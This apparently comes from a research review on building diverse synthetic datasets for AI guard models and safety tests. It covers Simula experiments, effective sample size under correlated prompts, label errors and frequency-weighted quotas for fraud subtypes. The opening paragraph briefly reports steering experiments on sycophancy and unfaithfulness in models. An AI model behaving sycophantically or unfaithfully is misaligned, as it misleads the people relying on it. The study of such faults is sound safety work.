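A score combining success, coherence and diversity tracked performance more consistently than one combining only success and coherence. Adding a diversity measure based on word sequences raised the correlation from −0.05 to 0.27 for unfaithfulness and from 0.38 to 0.43 for sycophancy. In the single-layer runs, the combined score reached correlations of 0.62 to 0.65. But the main experiment had only 28 runs per fault, and the strength of the steering changed success, coherence and diversity together, so the correlations can't show that greater diversity caused the better performance.

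#### Simula on cybersecurity, law and mathematics

Davidson and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on the versions of Simula's data described earlier, which provide broad coverage (topics from every level of the taxonomies), local variety (more varied and complex instructions) or both. They used the same several dataset sizes for each version, ran each setting ten times, and measured the model's accuracy on existing tests.

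Neither local variety nor broad coverage was reliable alone. On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, the benefit of local variety leveled off before that of broad coverage. When the model had to classify software weaknesses, local variety did much worse than the broader versions with 4,000 or 16,000 examples. Broad coverage alone did no better than the basic version on law exams, and on school mathematics it improved slightly more slowly as data was added. Combining the two improved accuracy on every dataset at every size.

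For a fraud dataset, this suggests covering many subtypes and varying the prompts within each. However, the tests measured knowledge and problem solving, and a guard model has a different task. The added complexity may also explain part of the effect of local variety.

Using several generators also diversifies data, but its effects on safety are mixed. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) reports that data from a single small model made small models more likely to give answers that were both harmful and well written. With a 70-billion-parameter model, more diverse sources increased that risk instead.

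### How repetition weakens a safety test

Variety is easier to justify for evaluations than for training, because part of the argument is statistical. A model that fails on one phishing prompt is likely to fail on similar ones, so 50 phishing prompts provide less information than 50 unrelated prompts.

Suppose a test has *n* prompts in equal groups of *m*, and the results within a group have correlation *r*. If one result has variance σ², the average of a group has variance

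σ² × [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*] / *m*

Without the correlation, the variance would be σ²/*m*. The correlation therefore multiplies it by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, and the test is only as precise as one with this many independent prompts:

effective sample size = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

If 500 prompts fall into ten groups of 50, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.4, the effective sample size is 500 / (1 + 49 × 0.4), or about 24. If the model fails on 20% of the prompts, a developer who treats all 500 as independent would report a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, when the actual margin is about 16 points.

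Writing more prompts for the same groups hardly helps. With *k* groups, the effective sample size can never exceed *k*/*r*, which is 25 in this example. More groups help much more:

| Prompts | Groups | Prompts per group | Effective sample size |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 500 | 10 | 50 | 24 |
| 5,000 | 10 | 500 | 25 |
| 500 | 100 | 5 | 192 |
| 500 | 500 | 1 | 500 |

Here *r* is the correlation between the model's results, not the cosine similarity between prompts. It can differ between models, so a developer has to estimate it from test results. The formula covers only random error in the groups the test includes, not the effect of missing subtypes.

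### Unrealistic and mislabeled prompts

Asking for rare subtypes can produce prompts that no real user would write or that don't belong to the category. When Rashid and colleagues reviewed their generated test data, 2% of the self-harm queries were about general mental health instead. In a sample of 700 queries with responses and automatic ratings, reviewers found 60 errors, or 8.6%. Such errors matter more in a small subtype. Two wrong labels would affect less than 1% of 300 phishing prompts but half of four charity-fraud prompts.

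Checking quality does not have to reduce variety. In the Simula experiments, a critic model rejected 2% to 61% of items, depending on the dataset, with little effect on diversity scores. It rejected the most on law exams, where the model that wrote the data answered only 57% of the real questions correctly. Training on harder questions did not help there. A generator that knows little about an obscure kind of fraud could have the same problem, so experts should check the labels on those prompts first.

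Quality checks can also create gaps in the training data. López-Ávila and colleagues needed an acceptable refusal for each harmful political prompt in theirs, but one attempt per prompt failed to produce one for 19.88% of the prompts. An ordinary pipeline would have dropped those prompts, even though they may have been the hardest cases. Retrying with progressively stronger instructions reduced the share to 0.20%.

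### Equal coverage, frequency and severity

An even spread over subtypes also doesn't reflect how often each one occurs in reality. If phishing is 75 times as common as charity fraud, improving a guard model slightly on phishing may prevent more harm than improving it greatly on charity fraud. But some rare harms are far more serious than common ones. *AgentDoG* (2026), which presents a guard model for AI agents, reports keeping rare combinations of risks in the training data because their impact could be high.

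A simple calculation shows how a developer could take both into account. Give each subtype a weight *w*ᵢ, equal to its frequency multiplied by its severity, and suppose that the error rate on a subtype is inversely proportional to its number of training prompts, *n*ᵢ. The expected damage is then proportional to

Σᵢ *w*ᵢ / *n*ᵢ

For a fixed total number of prompts, this sum is smallest when *w*ᵢ / *n*ᵢ² is the same for every subtype, because moving a prompt between subtypes then no longer reduces it. Each subtype's quota should therefore be proportional to the square root of its weight. The table applies this to the fraud example, assuming that real requests follow the same proportions as the generator's output and that all subtypes are equally severe.

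| Subtype | Prompts by frequency | Equal quotas | Square-root quotas |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Phishing | 300 | 50 | 164 |
| Insurance fraud | 30 | 50 | 52 |
| Charity fraud | 4 | 50 | 19 |

If each case of charity fraud did ten times as much damage as a case of any other subtype, its quota would rise to about 58, more than an equal share. The assumption about error rates is crude and doesn't account for what a model learns about one subtype from another. The calculation still shows that even a developer who cares only about total damage has reason to give rare subtypes more than a proportional share of the prompts.

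The frequency of each kind of fraud is also hard to know in advance, and it may change if people switch to the kinds a guard model misses. A developer without reliable estimates can reasonably start with equal quotas.

Testing can cover both realistic frequencies and all classes equally. *SIRF* (2026), which describes a model for finding risky accounts on a content platform, uses one test set of 1,000 accounts in the proportions seen on the live platform and another of 4,638 accounts, with about 200 for each detailed class. *Case as Judge* (2026), a paper on content moderation, reports the recall for the worst class and averages that give every class equal weight.

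These scores can differ widely. Suppose a guard model catches 95% of prompts about the three most common kinds of fraud, 80% about the middle seven and 30% about the ten rarest. Its recall is 89% when weighted by frequency, 57% when averaged over the 20 subtypes, and 30% on the worst subtype.
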